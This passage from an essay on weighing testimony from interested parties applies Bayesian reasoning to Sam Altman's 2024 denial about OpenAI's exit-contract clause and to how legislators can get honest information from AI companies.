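| 5. Why did this claim reach the listener? | Unreported tests, forgotten forecasts | How many people could have spoken, and whether they were free to |
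| 6. Who agrees, and on what separate evidence? | Experts who judged for themselves | Witnesses who saw different things |

The order of the questions matters because a good answer to the second can make the rest unnecessary. People tend to start with the fourth and argue about motives without consulting an existing document that would settle the matter.

Someone can use the six questions to check the factual parts of the claim that governments should license large models, but not the value judgment that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Alexandra observes that people still hold a person responsible for her actions when she follows the advice of someone morally wiser. A senator who votes for licensing because a Nobel Prize winner recommended it has to defend the vote herself. She can still learn from the winner's reasons, and it is worth asking which people they leave out.

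### Applying the questions to Altman's denial

In May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the clause in OpenAI's exit papers that let the company take back vested shares. This conduct claim is about what he knew and is separate from his claim that the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

Outsiders could not check the claim that day. Emails between Altman and whoever drafted the clause might have settled the question, but the public did not have them.

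Altman was certainly in a position to know whether he had been aware of the clause. But he would probably have claimed ignorance even if he had known, because ignorance was the least damaging explanation available. His admission that the clause existed is very credible because it went against his interest, but it adds little support to his claim of ignorance, which served his interest. Suppose he would have claimed ignorance 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. He would then be 1.5 times as likely to make the claim if it were true, so a reader who started at 50 percent should move to 60.

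Selection hardly matters here because a news report had just exposed the clause, and almost any chief executive would have had to respond. Agreement from colleagues would have added little support to Altman's account unless they had their own evidence, for example because they had prepared the papers without discussing them with him.

After Vox published the company papers with Altman's signature, the reader could return to the second question. Suppose the chance of finding his signature on such papers was 90 percent if he knew about the power to take back shares and 50 percent if he did not. The ratio for his claim is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which lowers the estimate from 60 percent to about 45 percent.

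At 45 percent, a reader should neither call Altman a liar nor take his word for it. The result depends heavily on the estimate that a chief executive would sign such papers unread 50 percent of the time. A reader who puts it at 10 percent would end at about 14 percent. The two readers disagree more about how closely chief executives read what they sign than about Altman's honesty, and a corporate lawyer could help them with the question about signing. Neither reader has to settle that question before deciding whether the law should allow such contracts.

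### What legislators can do that citizens can't

Legislators can change the conditions under which people speak, which citizens usually can't do. A committee can, for example, put a witness under oath. If the threat of prosecution cut the chance of the executive calling an unsafe model safe from 60 percent to 30, the same assurance would raise the legislator's estimate that the model is safe from 80 percent to 93 instead of 86. An oath works poorly on a vague word like "safe", because nobody could prove that the witness was lying, so it is much better to ask a specific question such as "Did any employee recommend delaying the release?"

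A committee can also demand contracts, emails and test records if its chair or a majority of its members agrees. Legislators in the minority can usually only make requests, as the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in 2026 did.

Legislators could address selection bias by requiring large developers to report each year how many employees raised safety concerns and how many of them later left. A confidential staff survey would be better because it would include worried employees who have not resigned and employees who are not worried.

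Finally, legislatures can pay for their own experts, as the US Congress did through its Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a more reliable guide to the truth when each expert judges the evidence independently. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion might set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and judge only the symptoms and test results. A committee could easily apply this by collecting written answers from each expert before any of them sees the others'.

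### The cost of trusting nobody

Someone who has read about leaked contracts, selective testimony and conflicts of interest may decide to believe no one. The Reuters Institute (2026) calls the extreme form of this distrust "epistemic nihilism", the view that no sources of knowledge can be trusted. Intelligence may not protect people from rejecting good evidence. Levy (2017) notes in *Due deference to denialism* that people who reject the scientific consensus on climate change or evolution often seem no less informed or rational than most people who accept it.

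Blanket distrust discards true information, and some of the most valuable information comes from biased speakers. The executive in the first example would call a safe model safe 95 percent of the time and an unsafe model safe 60 percent of the time, and so would decline to call the model safe 5 percent of the time if it were safe and 40 percent if it were not. If a legislator asks directly and the executive declines, the legislator's estimate of the probability that the model is safe should fall from 80 percent to 33 percent. A legislator who ignores all executives loses little by missing their reassurances, but also misses the warning when one declines to give them.

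Anyone who disregarded everything AI companies said would have missed Anthropic's May 2025 warning about weapons risks, which was some of the best evidence then available.

Doubt can also serve powerful interests. Anderson notes that fossil fuel industries fund much climate change denial. Those companies don't need the public to trust them, as long as enough people doubt the scientists.

Distrust can be self-fulfilling. Crawford and Sobel's model always has an outcome in which the regulator ignores every message, so the executive has no reason to make any message informative. An AI company that published an unflattering test result would then be treated the same as a company that hid one, so publishing would embarrass the company without benefiting it.
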